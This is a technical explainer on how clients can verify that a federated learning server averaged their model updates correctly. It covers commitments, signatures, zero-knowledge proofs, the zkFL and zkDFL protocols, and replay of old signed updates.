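# Verifying that a federated learning server averaged its clients' updates correctly

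## How a federated server averages updates, and the tools for checking it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. Phones, hospitals or banks each train a copy of the model on their own records and send the result to a central server, which combines the copies and sends the combined model back. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had in mind phone keyboards and photo apps, where the useful training data includes everything a person types, even passwords.

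They also conceded that the arrangement still requires some trust in the server. Each data owner, or client, knows what it sent and sees the average the server returns, but cannot tell from the average alone whether the server computed it honestly. Cryptographers have since proposed various ways to replace some of that trust with a check.

### One round of federated averaging

Training proceeds in rounds. In FedAvg (short for federated averaging), the algorithm that McMahan and colleagues introduced, a round goes like this:

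1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current model, which is a long list of numbers called parameters.
2. Each chosen client trains that model on its own data, making a fixed number of passes in small batches.
3. The client sends the server an update: either its new parameters or the change from the ones it received.
4. The server averages the updates, and the average becomes the model for the next round.

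The average gives more weight to clients with more data. If client k trained on n_k examples and returned the value w_k for some parameter, and n is the total number of examples across the clients in the round, the new value is

w_new = Σ (n_k / n) · w_k

and the server does the same for every parameter. Take a parameter that stands at 0.30 and three clients. Client A has 100 examples and returns 0.20, client B has 300 and returns 0.40, and client C has 600 and returns 0.50. The new value is 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.44. Had the clients sent changes instead (−0.10, +0.10 and +0.20), the weighted average would have been +0.14, and 0.30 + 0.14 is again 0.44. Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues, in *SoK*, a 2026 survey of verifiable federated learning, note that clients often send changes because this can cut communication costs.

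McMahan and colleagues tested whether averaging the parameters of separately trained networks gives a working network, using two digit recognizers, each trained on its own 600 images. The averaged network performed badly when the two started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same ones, it did better on the full training set than either original network. Every FedAvg round starts from a shared model, as in the second case.

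In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) pointed out that a client can multiply its update by its example count before sending it. The server then divides the sum of the scaled updates by the sum of the counts. In the example, the scaled values of 20, 120 and 300 sum to 440 and the counts sum to 1,000, so the average is 0.44. Checking a weighted average therefore means checking two sums, which the most efficient cryptographic tools can handle.

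### What a dishonest server can do

A server might cheat to bias the model or to save computation. Zhang and Yu (2022), in *Towards Verifiable Federated Learning*, add a financial motive, because in some systems the server also evaluates how much each client contributed and pays them accordingly. The table shows the possible deviations for the three clients above.

| What the server does | Example | Value it sends back |
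|---|---|---|
| Averages honestly | | 0.44 |
| Omits an update | Leaves out C | 0.35 |
| Replaces an update | Enters 0.10 for C instead of 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Inserts an update | Invents a client with 1,000 examples and the value −0.10 | 0.17 |
| Changes the weights | Counts all three clients equally | 0.37 |
| Reuses an old update (replay) | Enters the 0.30 that B sent last round | 0.41 |
| Sends different models to different clients (equivocation) | Sends A the honest average and B and C the one with C's update replaced | 0.44 to A, 0.20 to B and C |

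Client A knows its update of 0.20, its count of 100 examples, and the number the server returns. Every row of the table is consistent with these three values.

Clients can test the finished model's accuracy, but accuracy is weak evidence of how the server produced the model. Rizzini and colleagues cite a theoretical result that an untrusted trainer can plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for chosen behavior, that no efficient test can detect. They conclude that clients need evidence about the computation itself.

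How much evidence is needed depends on how badly the server might behave. An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol but studies everything it receives to learn about the clients' data. A malicious server may do anything. Korneev and Ramon (2024), in *Sok*, a survey of federated learning among moderate numbers of known organizations, place a "forger" between the two, which may falsify data but otherwise follows the protocol. By their classification, most published schemes for checking the average assume a forger. Zhang and Yu found that schemes also commonly assume that clients upload truthful updates and only the server cheats.

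A curious server threatens privacy, while one that falsifies the result threatens integrity, meaning the correctness of that result. A server may compute the average correctly while reading every client's update, or announce a false total without being able to read any of them. Protocols tend to address only one of these threats. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) aims to expose a server that omits, re-weights or replaces updates at will, but it gives the server every update in plaintext. Bonawitz and colleagues hide the individual updates, but in their basic threat model the server computes the sum honestly.

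### Commitments

Most designs for checking a plaintext average start with each client publishing a commitment to its update, which fixes the update without revealing it. To commit to a number, a client combines it with a random number and publishes the result. Later it can open the commitment by revealing both numbers, and anyone can redo the calculation and compare the results.

*An Accurate, Scalable and Verifiable Protocol for Federated Differentially Private Averaging* (2020) applies commitments to private averaging and formally defines the two properties that make them useful. A commitment scheme is *hiding* if the published value reveals nothing about the committed number. It is *binding* if no efficient algorithm can find two different numbers, with randomness for each, that produce the same commitment.

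The scheme that recurs in this field comes from Pedersen (1992), in *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing*. It works with remainders after division by a large prime p. A second large prime q divides p − 1, and among the remainders there is a set of exactly q numbers, closed under multiplication, from which everyone agrees on two, g and h. The commitment to a number w with randomness s is

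g^w · h^s mod p

The exponent that turns g into h, called the discrete logarithm of h, must be unknown to everyone. Pedersen suggested that a trusted center could choose g and h, or that the participants could choose them together using a coin-flipping protocol.

Hiding holds without any assumption about computing power, because a random s makes the commitment equally likely to be any of the q numbers in the set, whatever w is. Binding is weaker because it does depend on such an assumption. Anyone who finds two openings of one commitment, so that g^w · h^s = g^w′ · h^s′ with w different from w′, can rearrange the equation to get the forbidden exponent, (w − w′) / (s′ − s) mod q. Cheating is therefore as hard as computing a discrete logarithm, and no published method makes that feasible for ordinary computers in a well-chosen large group. If that changed, a server could open commitments to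 false sums, but old commitments would still reveal nothing about the updates inside them.

What makes the scheme fit averaging is a property called homomorphism. Multiply two commitments and the exponents add:

(g^w₁ · h^s₁) · (g^w₂ · h^s₂) = g^(w₁+w₂) · h^(s₁+s₂)

Multiplying commitments gives a commitment to the sum of the numbers inside them. Raising a commitment to the power n_k gives a commitment to n_k times the number inside, which accounts for the weights. A client can therefore check a total against everyone's commitments without seeing anyone else's update.

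### From parameters to integers

Exponents have to be whole numbers, but model parameters are fractions like 0.30 or −0.10. Lesaignoux and colleagues convert them with fixed-point encoding, which multiplies each value by 2^λ and rounds down, where λ sets the precision. With λ = 8, the multiplier is 256, so 0.30 becomes 76 and −0.10 becomes −26. Each conversion changes the value by less than 1/256. Floating-point arithmetic would avoid the conversion, but proving statements about it takes far too much computation.

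Arithmetic on the encoded numbers is then done modulo q. The value −26 is stored as q − 26, and a sum that reaches q wraps around to zero, so a total that is too large looks the same as a small one. Lesaignoux and colleagues prevent this by choosing parameters that keep every value in the computation below q/2 in absolute value.

Protocols that hide updates behind random masks also need integers, as *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019) notes. Bonawitz and colleagues clip and scale each update into a fixed range, round it, and pick a modulus large enough for the largest possible sum. If 1,024 clients each contribute a 16-bit number, the sum needs 26 bits.

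### A check modulo 23

A toy example of the whole check uses p = 23, q = 11, g = 4 and h = 9. Two clients hold the encoded updates 3 and 5, and pick the random values 2 and 7.

- The first client publishes 4^3 · 9^2 mod 23. Since 4^3 leaves 18 and 9^2 leaves 12, the commitment is 18 · 12 = 216, which leaves 9.
- The second publishes 4^5 · 9^7 mod 23. Here the factors leave 12 and 4, and 48 leaves 2.

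Both clients send their openings privately to the server. The server adds the updates to get 8 and the randomness to get 9, and announces both totals. Anyone can multiply the published commitments, 9 · 2 = 18, and compare the product with 4^8 · 9^9 mod 23. Since 4^8 mod 23 = 9 and 9^9 mod 23 = 2, this is also 18, and the check passes.

Suppose the server instead announces a sum of 9 with the same total randomness. The verifier computes 4^9 · 9^9 ≡ 13 · 2 = 26 ≡ 3 (mod 23). The result should be 18, so the verifier rejects the false sum.

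A group this small gives no security. Anyone can try all eleven exponents and find that 4^8 leaves a remainder of 9, which reveals the relation between g and h that nobody should know. The commitment is then no longer binding, because the server can make the false sum 9 pass by pairing it with the randomness 2, since 4^9 · 9^2 also leaves a remainder of 18. The wrap-around is just as serious, because a true sum of 19 would pass for 8. Real systems use groups whose order is hundreds of bits long, and they need a commitment for each parameter if they follow the scheme of Lesaignoux and colleagues. For the larger of the two digit recognizers that McMahan and colleagues describe, that would be 1,663,370 commitments per client per round.

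In a proper group, a passing check shows that the announced sum matches the commitments that the verifier multiplied. The check would still pass if the server had made the second commitment itself, copied it and its opening from last week, or left a third client's commitment off the list. It also doesn't show whether 3 and 5 came from honest training.

### Who made a commitment, and when

Digital signatures show which client made a commitment. Under the US standard, NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, each signer has a private key for generating signatures and a matching public key that anyone can use to verify them. If a client signs its commitment, the server cannot alter the commitment or make up a new one in that client's name. IEEE's *Digital signatures* points out that a signature does not provide secrecy, so the commitment itself must still hide the client's update.

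All of this assumes that verifiers know which public key belongs to which client. For that they need a directory, usually a public key infrastructure in which a trusted authority issues certificates that tie keys to identities. Without one, a server can generate any number of key pairs and sign for clients that don't exist. Hospitals in a consortium can set up a directory fairly easily, but doing so for phones is harder. Bonawitz and colleagues wrote that mobile devices generally cannot authenticate one another, and they accepted that a server relaying the keys could impersonate users to each other.

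If a client signs only its commitment, the signature stays valid in every later round, so the server can replay both. Round binding prevents this by having the client include the round number and a session identifier in what it signs. The server can still equivocate by showing different signed lists to different readers. Protocols designed to prevent this have everyone read from one bulletin board, a public record where entries can be added but not changed.

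Choosing a signature algorithm has recently become less routine. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies did not name the algorithms, so it is unclear whether commonly used signatures are affected, but the newer post-quantum standards are not.

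### Proving a statement without opening anything

Opening a commitment is fine for a total that everyone will learn anyway. When the numbers must stay hidden, a party can use a zero-knowledge proof to convince others of a fact about them, for example that a committed update lies within an allowed range. An honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true statement (completeness), a cheating prover has a negligible chance of convincing the verifier of a false one (soundness), and the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the statement (zero knowledge).

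The simplest example is a proof that someone knows how to open a commitment. In the toy group, the first client's commitment is 9, which commits to the value 3 with randomness 2.

1. The client picks two fresh random numbers, say 1 and 1, and sends 4^1 · 9^1 mod 23 = 13.
2. The verifier replies with a random challenge, say 2.
3. The client multiplies its secrets by the challenge, adds the fresh numbers, and sends the results: 1 + 2 · 3 = 7 and 1 + 2 · 2 = 5.
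4. The verifier computes 4^7 · 9^5 mod 23, which is 18, and compares it with 13 · 9^2 mod 23, also 18.

The fresh random numbers mask the 3 and the 2 in the answers. A client that didn't know an opening would have to guess the challenge in advance, with a one-in-eleven chance of success here and a negligible chance in a large group. In practice, the prover derives the challenge from a hash of its message and the statement, a method called the Fiat–Shamir heuristic, so it can publish the whole proof without waiting for a verifier.

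Proving more complex statements takes more computation. According to *An Accurate, Scalable and Verifiable Protocol for Federated Differentially Private Averaging*, the proof above takes the prover two exponentiations, while a basic proof that a number lies in a 16-bit range takes about 160, because the prover has to commit to the number bit by bit. Repeating that range proof for a million parameters is a heavy load, although newer range proofs are much more compact. The server can also be a prover, as in zkFL, where it proves that it combined the clients' updates correctly.

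### Hiding updates from the server

Secure aggregation is a protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the clients' updates and nothing more about any single one. In the version by Bonawitz and colleagues, each pair of clients agrees on a random number to use as a mask. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel when the server sums the updates.

Suppose three clients hold 3, 5 and 6, and all arithmetic is modulo 100. The first and second share the mask 40, the first and third share 25, and the second and third share 70. The first client sends 3 + 40 + 25 = 68. The second sends 5 − 40 + 70 = 35, and the third sends 6 − 25 − 70, which is 11 modulo 100. Each message looks random to the server, but the three add up to 114, or 14 modulo 100, which equals 3 + 5 + 6.

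Phones often drop out, and if one vanishes after the others have applied their masks, its masks no longer cancel. So the phones give one another shares of their mask secrets beforehand, and those that remain can help the server remove the uncancelled masks. But a server could falsely report a phone as missing and collect the shares that unmask its update. To prevent this, Bonawitz and colleagues add a private mask to every update. For each phone, the remaining phones will release shares of either the pairwise masks or the private one, never both.

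The protocol gives clients privacy, but with 1,024 clients and about a million 16-bit parameters each, clients must send 1.73 times as much data as they would without it. It guarantees a correct sum only if all parties are honest, so a dishonest server that recovers a sum of 14 can still report 15 to everyone.

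## zkFL: commitments, signatures and a proof from the server

*zkFL* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a protocol built from Pedersen commitments, signatures and a zero-knowledge proof. Unlike secure aggregation, it lets the server read every update in plaintext, but the server must prove that it added them up correctly. If the updates add up to 14 and the server reports 15, it has no valid proof for that total, so the clients reject it. Wang and colleagues released the first version in October 2023 and published the work in *IEEE Transactions on Big Data* in May 2024. In July 2025 they revised the public manuscript, raising their estimate of how much data each client sends.

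Before zkFL, researchers had used zero-knowledge proofs in federated learning mostly to check the clients. In RoFL and RiseFL, for example, clients prove that their updates meet certain constraints, and the designers assume that the server follows the protocol. Wang and colleagues drop that assumption and consider a server that may discard updates from honest clients, replace them with fakes, or insert extra ones. They were concerned about Sybil attacks, in which one party simulates many clients, and about servers that favor updates from clients they have already compromised.

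zkFL has two goals. The clients must notice and stop training if the server tampers with the sum in any of these ways, and nobody outside the group of clients and server should learn the combined update. The paper leaves attacks in which the server reconstructs training data from the plaintext updates to future work.

### A round of zkFL

The basic protocol, without a blockchain, goes like this:

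1. Before training, the server and all the clients generate key pairs. Each client learns the other clients' public keys, for example through a public key infrastructure.
2. In each round, client i trains the model and obtains its update w_i. It picks a random number s_i, computes the commitment Enc(w_i) = g^(w_i) · h^(s_i), and signs the commitment to get the signature sig_i.
3. The client sends the server all four items: w_i, s_i, Enc(w_i) and sig_i.
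4. The server adds the updates to get w, multiplies the commitments to get Enc(w), and signs Enc(w). It then generates a proof π that it has done the work correctly.
5. The server sends w, Enc(w) and π to the clients.
6. Each client verifies π. If the proof is valid, the client starts the next round of training from w.

Wang and colleagues call the commitment an encryption and write it as "Enc", but no key can decrypt it. The server knows the committed number only because the client also sends the opening.

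With one commitment per parameter, a client training ResNet18, a common image classifier, makes more than 11 million of them per round.

The server in zkFL computes an unweighted sum of the clients' updates. This was enough for the experiments, where every client held the same amount of data and the server could divide the sum by the number of clients. Verifying a weighted average would also require checking the sum of the clients' example counts, which the published protocol doesn't do.

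### What the server proves

The proof is a zk-SNARK, or "zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge". "Succinct" means the proof is short, and "non-interactive" means it is a single message, so the server can send the same proof to everyone.

To use a zk-SNARK, the designers first write the claim as an arithmetic circuit, a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications. A key-generation algorithm turns the circuit into a proving key and a verification key. The prover then feeds the circuit a public input, called the statement, and a secret input, called the witness. To check the proof, the verifier needs only the verification key and the statement.

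For n clients, zkFL uses these inputs:

statement = (Enc(w₁), sig₁, …, Enc(wₙ), sigₙ, Enc(w))

witness = (w₁, s₁, …, wₙ, sₙ, w)

The circuit outputs 0, which here means success, if and only if three conditions hold:

- Enc(w_i) = g^(w_i) · h^(s_i) for every client i, so the server knows a correct opening of each commitment.
- w = w₁ + … + wₙ, so the total is right.
- Client i made the signature sig_i, for every client i.

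In the earlier example modulo 23, where the two clients committed to 3 and 5, the statement would be (9, sig₁, 2, sig₂, 18) and the witness would be (3, 2, 5, 7, 8).

That example needed no zk-SNARK, because the server announced the sum and the total randomness. The zkFL proof takes far more computation, but it lets someone check the sum without learning it. Hiding the sum does little for clients, who receive the new model anyway, but it matters when outsiders do the checking, as in the blockchain version.

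None of the three conditions includes Enc(w). A client that has all the commitments can multiply them and compare the result with Enc(w). But to confirm that the w it received is the value committed to in Enc(w), the client would also need the total randomness, which the server doesn't send in the published protocol.

### Omitted, replaced and inserted updates

Wang and colleagues argue for the protocol's security from the sum that each kind of tampering produces. If the server leaves out client j's update, it gets the sum of everyone else's updates. If it replaces that update, it gets the same sum plus a fake value, and if it inserts an extra update, it gets the true sum plus a fake value. They argue that none of these sums satisfies the circuit, so by the proof system's soundness the server has only a negligible chance of producing a proof that passes.

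The argument in the zkFL paper mistakenly has the circuit output 0 for a cheating server, although the paper defines 0 as success. The reasoning works if the output is anything other than 0.

In the small example, suppose the server leaves out client 2 and announces a total of 3. As long as both commitments are in the statement, the total has to be 3 + 5 = 8, so the server has no valid witness for 3.

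Suppose the server tries to count client 2's update as 4 instead of 5. In a group of realistic size, it cannot open the client's commitment to 4, because Pedersen commitments are binding. It could make a new commitment to 4, such as 4^4 · 9^7 mod 23 = 12, but client 2 never signed 12. The server also cannot invent a client 3 without a signature that matches a key in the directory.

The server's proof covers the signatures because, without them, the server could make up every commitment, open them all, add the numbers correctly and prove that it had done so.

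Checking the signatures inside the circuit lets a client verify the openings, the sum and the signatures together by verifying one proof. The check is not there for secrecy, since the signatures are in the public statement. The clients also know one another's public keys, so each client could instead verify the signatures one at a time. Including the check makes the circuit larger, so the server takes longer to produce the proof.

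A server could also drop client 2 completely by removing its update from the sum and its commitment and signature from the statement. The statement is then (9, sig₁, 9), the total of 3 is correct for the one client listed, and the proof is valid. Client 2 can still notice that its commitment is missing, because the commitments are public inputs to the proof. Rizzini and colleagues list zkFL among the systems that counter selective dropping for this reason. A missing commitment may also mean that the client's message got lost, and Wang and colleagues don't describe how a client could show others that the server had received it.

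A client needs the whole statement to verify the proof and to look for its own commitment. The published steps have the server send only w, Enc(w) and π, and don't specify how clients obtain the other commitments and signatures. By the paper's estimates, the commitments for one ResNet50 update take up at least 491 MB, so the list for 32 clients would exceed 15 GB.

The signatures are also only as trustworthy as the directory of keys. Rizzini and colleagues found that none of the 13 systems they surveyed, including zkFL, fully stops an attacker from registering many identities to gain influence over the average. They suggest requiring deposits, setting quotas, or having a trusted party vouch for identities. The message a zkFL client signs also contains no round number, which matters if someone resends a signed message from an earlier round.

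The proof also doesn't verify how clients trained. The survey classes zkFL as a defense against a malicious server when clients are honest, and the server adds a correctly signed update to the sum even if the client trained on bad data. Lesaignoux and colleagues extend the server's proof to cover the filtering of suspicious updates.

### Experiments and running times

Wang and colleagues tested zkFL on two standard tasks. They used three ResNet and three DenseNet models to classify the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset, and three LSTMs, an older type of language model, to predict the next word in the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text. The LSTMs had one, two and three layers. The nine networks had between 7 million and 23.5 million parameters. For each network, the researchers divided the training data equally among 1, 4, 8, 16 or 32 clients.

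zkFL implements its cryptography in the programming language Rust, and its tests ran on a machine with an NVIDIA Tesla T4 graphics card. Its commitments use points on the elliptic curve Curve25519 instead of remainders modulo a prime, but they combine in the same way. Its proofs use Halo2, a system from the cryptocurrency Zcash.

A client took 10 to 20 minutes to commit to an update for ResNet18 and 25 to 45 minutes for ResNet34, which has almost twice as many parameters. The server's aggregation time grew roughly in proportion to the number of clients. Of the networks compared, ResNet50 had the longest proving time, about 54.7 minutes, and checking the proof took about half as long. The table combines approximate times collected by Rizzini and colleagues with the parameter counts and estimated proof sizes from the zkFL paper.

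| Network | Parameters | Generating the proof | Checking the proof | Estimated proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 11,181,642 | 15 min | 7.5 min | 299 KB |
| LSTM, three layers | 23,165,600 | 40 min | 20 min | 619 KB |
| ResNet50 | 23,528,522 | 55 min | 27 min | 628 KB |

Wang and colleagues see the ratio between the two times as an advantage, because the server has much more computing power than the clients. Both times are for a single round. Rizzini and colleagues list the experiments as running for 100 rounds, so at 27 minutes per round, a client would spend 45 hours checking proofs for ResNet50. The intended clients include phones and tablets, which would probably be slower than the test machine.

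People usually choose SNARKs because checking a proof is much faster than redoing the work. A likely reason zkFL gains so little is the size of its statement, which contains a commitment for every parameter of every client. Under the definition Wang and colleagues adopt, verification time grows in proportion to that size.

The number of clients should also affect the server's proving time, because each one adds openings and a signature to the circuit. The discussion of proving times compares networks but omits how many clients' updates the proofs covered.

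Models trained with zkFL reached the same accuracy on images and the same perplexity, a measure of prediction error, on text as models trained without it for the same number of passes over the data. This is expected, because committing to an update does not alter it. The comparison counts training passes, so it leaves out the time that clients spend committing and checking. Wang and colleagues also do not explain how they convert parameters to the integers that commitments require.

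### How much data clients send

The proof sizes in the table are estimates that Wang and colleagues derived from the number of parameters and from figures in the original paper on Halo, the predecessor of Halo2. All nine estimates come to about 27 bytes per thousand parameters, so they grow with the model, even though Wang and colleagues define a zk-SNARK as having a proof whose size stays constant as the statement grows. This discrepancy barely affects the total, because even the largest estimated proof is tiny compared with the commitments.

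The commitments are what the 2025 revision changed. The paper originally put the data that each client sends at roughly twice the amount in ordinary federated learning. Rizzini and colleagues still list the extra upload for ResNet50 as 491 MB, the same size as the plaintext update. The revision estimates that the commitments take up twice as much space as the update, which brings the total to three times the original amount:

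491 MB + 2 × 491 MB + 628 KB ≈ 1,473.61 MB

The revision is not entirely consistent. A table of communication volume now has a column for commitments marked "2×", but it still lists the same sizes as for the plaintext updates. The sum above also counts the proof as sent by the client, although the server generates it in the protocol.

Sending this much data takes 11.79 seconds at 1 gigabit per second, and Wang and colleagues conclude that clients on wireless or mobile connections can handle the upload. But many mobile connections are much slower. At 20 megabits per second, the same upload takes almost ten minutes.

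The threefold increase also depends on a large starting figure. A 491 MB update for 23.5 million parameters uses about 21 bytes per parameter, while ordinary training software typically uses four or fewer. At four bytes per parameter, the plaintext update would be about 94 MB, and the estimated 982 MB of commitments would be more than ten times its size.

### Having miners check the proof

Since checking takes so long, Wang and colleagues also designed a version in which blockchain miners do it for the clients. A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers maintain together, and miners are the participants that validate new entries. This version changes the protocol as follows:

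1. The key pairs of the clients and the server also serve as their addresses on the blockchain.
2. In each round, verifiable random functions determine which clients take part. The output of such a function looks random, but comes with a proof that the key holder computed it correctly. The miners receive and verify the selected clients' public keys.
3. The selected clients train, commit and sign as before, and send the server the same four items.
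4. The server sends w and Enc(w) to the clients, and broadcasts Enc(w) and π to the miners.
5. The miners verify π. If it is valid, they add a hash of Enc(w), a short fingerprint of the data, to the blockchain.
6. Before the next round, the newly selected clients look for this hash on the blockchain. They train on w only if they find it.

The random selection addresses the risk that a server could keep picking clients it controls, which a correct sum cannot prevent. The miners learn neither the updates nor the new model. Rizzini and colleagues also count the published hash as protection against equivocation.

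In each round, a client still trains and commits, but it looks up a hash instead of checking a proof. The miners check the proof, so they need to receive the commitments. Wang and colleagues suggest keeping these large files on a decentralized storage network such as IPFS or Filecoin, so that the server doesn't have to broadcast them repeatedly. They also propose recursive proofs, which break a long computation into smaller parts, prove each part and combine the results.

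Storing only a hash keeps the ledger entry's storage fee low. Ethereum charges for storage and computation in units called gas, and storing 256 bits costs 20,000 gas. An earlier design by some of the same researchers keeps the whole model on the blockchain. A 1 MB model fills 31,250 slots of 256 bits, so that design would need 625 million gas for storage. zkFL needs 20,000 gas for a model of any size.

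Neither figure includes computation. Ethereum produces a block about every 12 seconds, but checking the ResNet50 proof took about 27 minutes on the test machine, so miners could not fit that check into their normal work on a block.

Clients also have to wait until the hash is unlikely to disappear from the ledger. Wang and colleagues estimate this wait at about an hour for Bitcoin and 15 minutes for Ethereum. They plotted training with four clients under these delays and found that the models still converged, but later. For Ethereum, the original paper contains only calculations based on storage prices and confirmation times, although Rizzini and colleagues describe zkFL as deployed there.

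### zkFDL, and another system called zkFL

In *zkDFL*, Ahmadi and Nourmohammadi (2023) also have the server prove its arithmetic, but using hashes instead of commitments. They first called the system zkFDL, and the survey by Rizzini and colleagues keeps that name. As in zkFL, the server reads the updates in plaintext. Ahmadi and Nourmohammadi call it a "trusted centralized server", although the proof exists so that clients don't have to trust its calculations.

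The server hashes each client's update and averages the updates, weighting each by the amount of data the client has. It then proves that it averaged the same numbers it hashed. The hash function, MiMC7, repeatedly adds constants to a number and raises the result to the seventh power, which takes few steps in an arithmetic circuit.

Two smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain, check the server's work. Each client submits a hash of its update to one contract, which adds up the hashes and compares the total with the server's. The other contract verifies the proof. A client can also look for its own hash in the server's list, much as a zkFL client looks for its commitment.

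Using hashes instead of commitments makes clients depend on the proof for the arithmetic, because nobody can combine the hashes of several updates into the hash of their sum. But the public data stays small, because one short hash stands for an entire update, while zkFL needs a commitment for every parameter. In tests on a simulated Ethereum network, the contracts used about 1.4 million gas with 10 clients and 1.8 million with 20, regardless of the size of the model. Averaging the models on the blockchain itself would have used between 160 million and 2 billion gas.

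Ahmadi and Nourmohammadi generate their proofs with Groth16, a zk-SNARK that requires a trusted setup. Before anyone can make or check a proof, a group of participants must jointly generate the keys, and each must delete the secret numbers it contributed. The keys are safe to use if at least one participant is honest. Participants must repeat part of this procedure whenever the circuit changes. The Halo line of proof systems, which zkFL uses, was designed to avoid a trusted setup.

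The experiments used very small networks, trained to recognize 19 everyday and sports activities from body-worn motion sensors. Judging by its layer sizes, the largest network had about 4,000 parameters. With 10 clients, its circuit had about 812,000 constraints, the equations that a proof must satisfy, and the server needed 5.25 GB of memory. Doubling the number of clients to 20 roughly doubled the constraints to 1.6 million and raised memory use to about 12 GB.

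ResNet50 has almost 6,000 times as many parameters as that network. Wang and colleagues don't report constraint counts or memory use for their Halo2 proofs, so it is hard to tell why zkFL could handle a much larger model.

A different group, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), later used the name *zkFL* for a separate protocol with similar proofs. It is designed for drones, airships and other aircraft that train a model together over unreliable wireless links. The server checks for signs that a client is malicious, adjusts the clients' weights accordingly, and attaches a zk-SNARK to each round's result.

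## Replay of earlier signed updates

A client's signature prevents the server from altering or inventing that client's update, but the server can still take an update the client signed in an earlier round and count it as current. In the first example with three clients, the server did this with client B's old value of 0.30, and the average came to 0.41 instead of 0.44. Korneev and Ramon observed that some published schemes for checking the average would accept such a result.

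### Schemes that accept any signed value

The observation concerns a scheme that Xianglong Zhang and others presented in 2020 and SVeriFL, which Gao, He and Gao published in 2023. In both, the clients sign their data, and the server combines the signatures as well as the updates. The signatures rely on bilinear pairings, functions on elliptic-curve points that let a verifier check many signatures in one step. Korneev and Ramon call this approach redundant aggregation because the server also adds up values that the model doesn't need, as evidence that it added up the updates correctly.

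A result that passes the check must come from values that the clients signed. But Korneev and Ramon point out that a malicious server can combine any signed values, including those from previous rounds, and still pass. They say the signature-based schemes catch omitted and inserted updates, but don't catch an update being replaced with another one that the same client signed.

The scheme by Zhang and others has this weakness, though its server's extra work grows with the number of clients but not with the size of the model. In VerSA, another redundant-aggregation scheme, the extra work grows with both. Korneev and Ramon attribute the smaller workload in Zhang's scheme to its weaker threat model. SVeriFL has the same weakness, but its server's extra work still grows with both the number of clients and the size of the model, and it also needs a trusted authority.

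Korneev and Ramon don't claim that replay works against a third scheme, SVFL, by Luo, Al-Kuwari and Ding, but they warn that the concern about signed values calls for caution here too. SVFL uses homomorphic signatures, which anyone can combine into a valid signature on the sum of the signed values. Luo, Al-Kuwari and Ding considered a malicious server, but in their comparison, Korneev and Ramon put SVFL's server in the weaker category of forger.

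These arguments are based on the schemes' designs, and the survey reports no experiment that tests them. Whether a scheme accepts an old value depends on exactly what its clients sign. The arguments come from the survey's 2024 preprint, which later appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* as *A Survey on Verifiable Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Korneev and Ramon, 2025).

The survey assumes that participating organizations care about their reputations and cheat only where others can't detect it. A gap in the check is therefore more serious, because concern for reputation deters only cheating that might be detected. Korneev and Ramon note that weak threat models are common in this setting but advise against them in practice, since a protocol that resists malicious behavior discourages participants from trying it.

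### Authenticity and freshness

A client verifies a signature using the message, the signature and the signer's public key. The check doesn't use the current time, so a signature that was valid last month is still valid today unless someone has revoked the key. A valid signature shows that the key's owner approved the message and nobody has changed it since (authenticity), but not that the owner made it for the present occasion (freshness). For example, a parent's signed but undated note reading "Please let Anna leave early today" is still authentic after the day the parent meant.

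A commitment doesn't include a date either. In the check modulo 23, the two clients' commitments were 9 and 2, and their product, 18, was a commitment to the sum, 8. If the second client had made its commitment to 5 a week earlier, the product would still be a commitment to 8. The sum is correct for the commitments used, whenever the clients made them.

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't prevent replay if the statement it proves doesn't identify the round. A proof about old commitments is then still a valid proof of a true statement. Replay therefore doesn't require anyone to forge a signature, open a commitment to a false value or prove something untrue.

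A verifier can confirm that a message is fresh only if it contains a value that ties it to the current round. This value can be a timestamp, a nonce (a random number used only once), or the round number combined with a session identifier. The verifier also has to know which value to expect, so it matters who chooses the value and who checks it.

Sentinel, one of the systems that Rizzini and colleagues surveyed, uses random challenges to detect replayed updates. At the start of each round, the server sends every client a new challenge. Trusted hardware on the client's device records how the training proceeds, then signs a hash of the record, the update and the challenge. If a client resent last round's report, the server would find the wrong challenge in it. The challenge protects the server from its clients, but Sentinel's designers assume that the server is honest. To detect a server reusing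 old updates, other clients would need a challenge or round number that they could check themselves.

Ordinary secure connections have a similar limit. They can stop an outsider from replaying a client's message to the server, but the server receives the signed update legitimately, and the connection does not restrict what the server does with it afterwards.

### What the zkFL paper specifies

zkFL's clients sign commitments and its server proves that it added up the updates, so the same question arises there. Wang and colleagues don't include replay among the three server deviations they consider. One could treat an old update as one of the fake replacements on their list, but "fake" describes it poorly, because the client did create and sign it.

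The paper's security argument relies on the signatures and the proof system's soundness, neither of which shows when a client made its commitment. In the published protocol, each client signs the commitment to its update. Neither this signed message nor the public statement the server proves includes a round number, session identifier, nonce or timestamp. The blockchain version uses the same message and statement.

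Wang and colleagues also don't say whether their software adds anything to the message before signing it, whether anyone keeps a list of commitments from earlier rounds, or whether clients ever change their keys. In the blockchain version, the ledger records when miners accepted a combined commitment, but the paper describes no check on when the clients signed the individual commitments in it.

A client that obtains the full statement can detect a replay of its own update by checking whether the statement contains its current commitment or an older one. The client chooses new randomness in every round, so the two commitments would almost certainly differ even if the updates were identical. Other clients can't easily detect the replay, because the older commitment also has a valid signature and is designed to reveal nothing about the update inside.

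Korneev and Ramon discuss zkFL separately from the signature-based schemes and don't extend their remark about replay to it. They observe that zkFL's proofs let clients check the integrity of the sum without communicating with one another. This saves messages, but clients then don't hear directly from one another which commitments are current.

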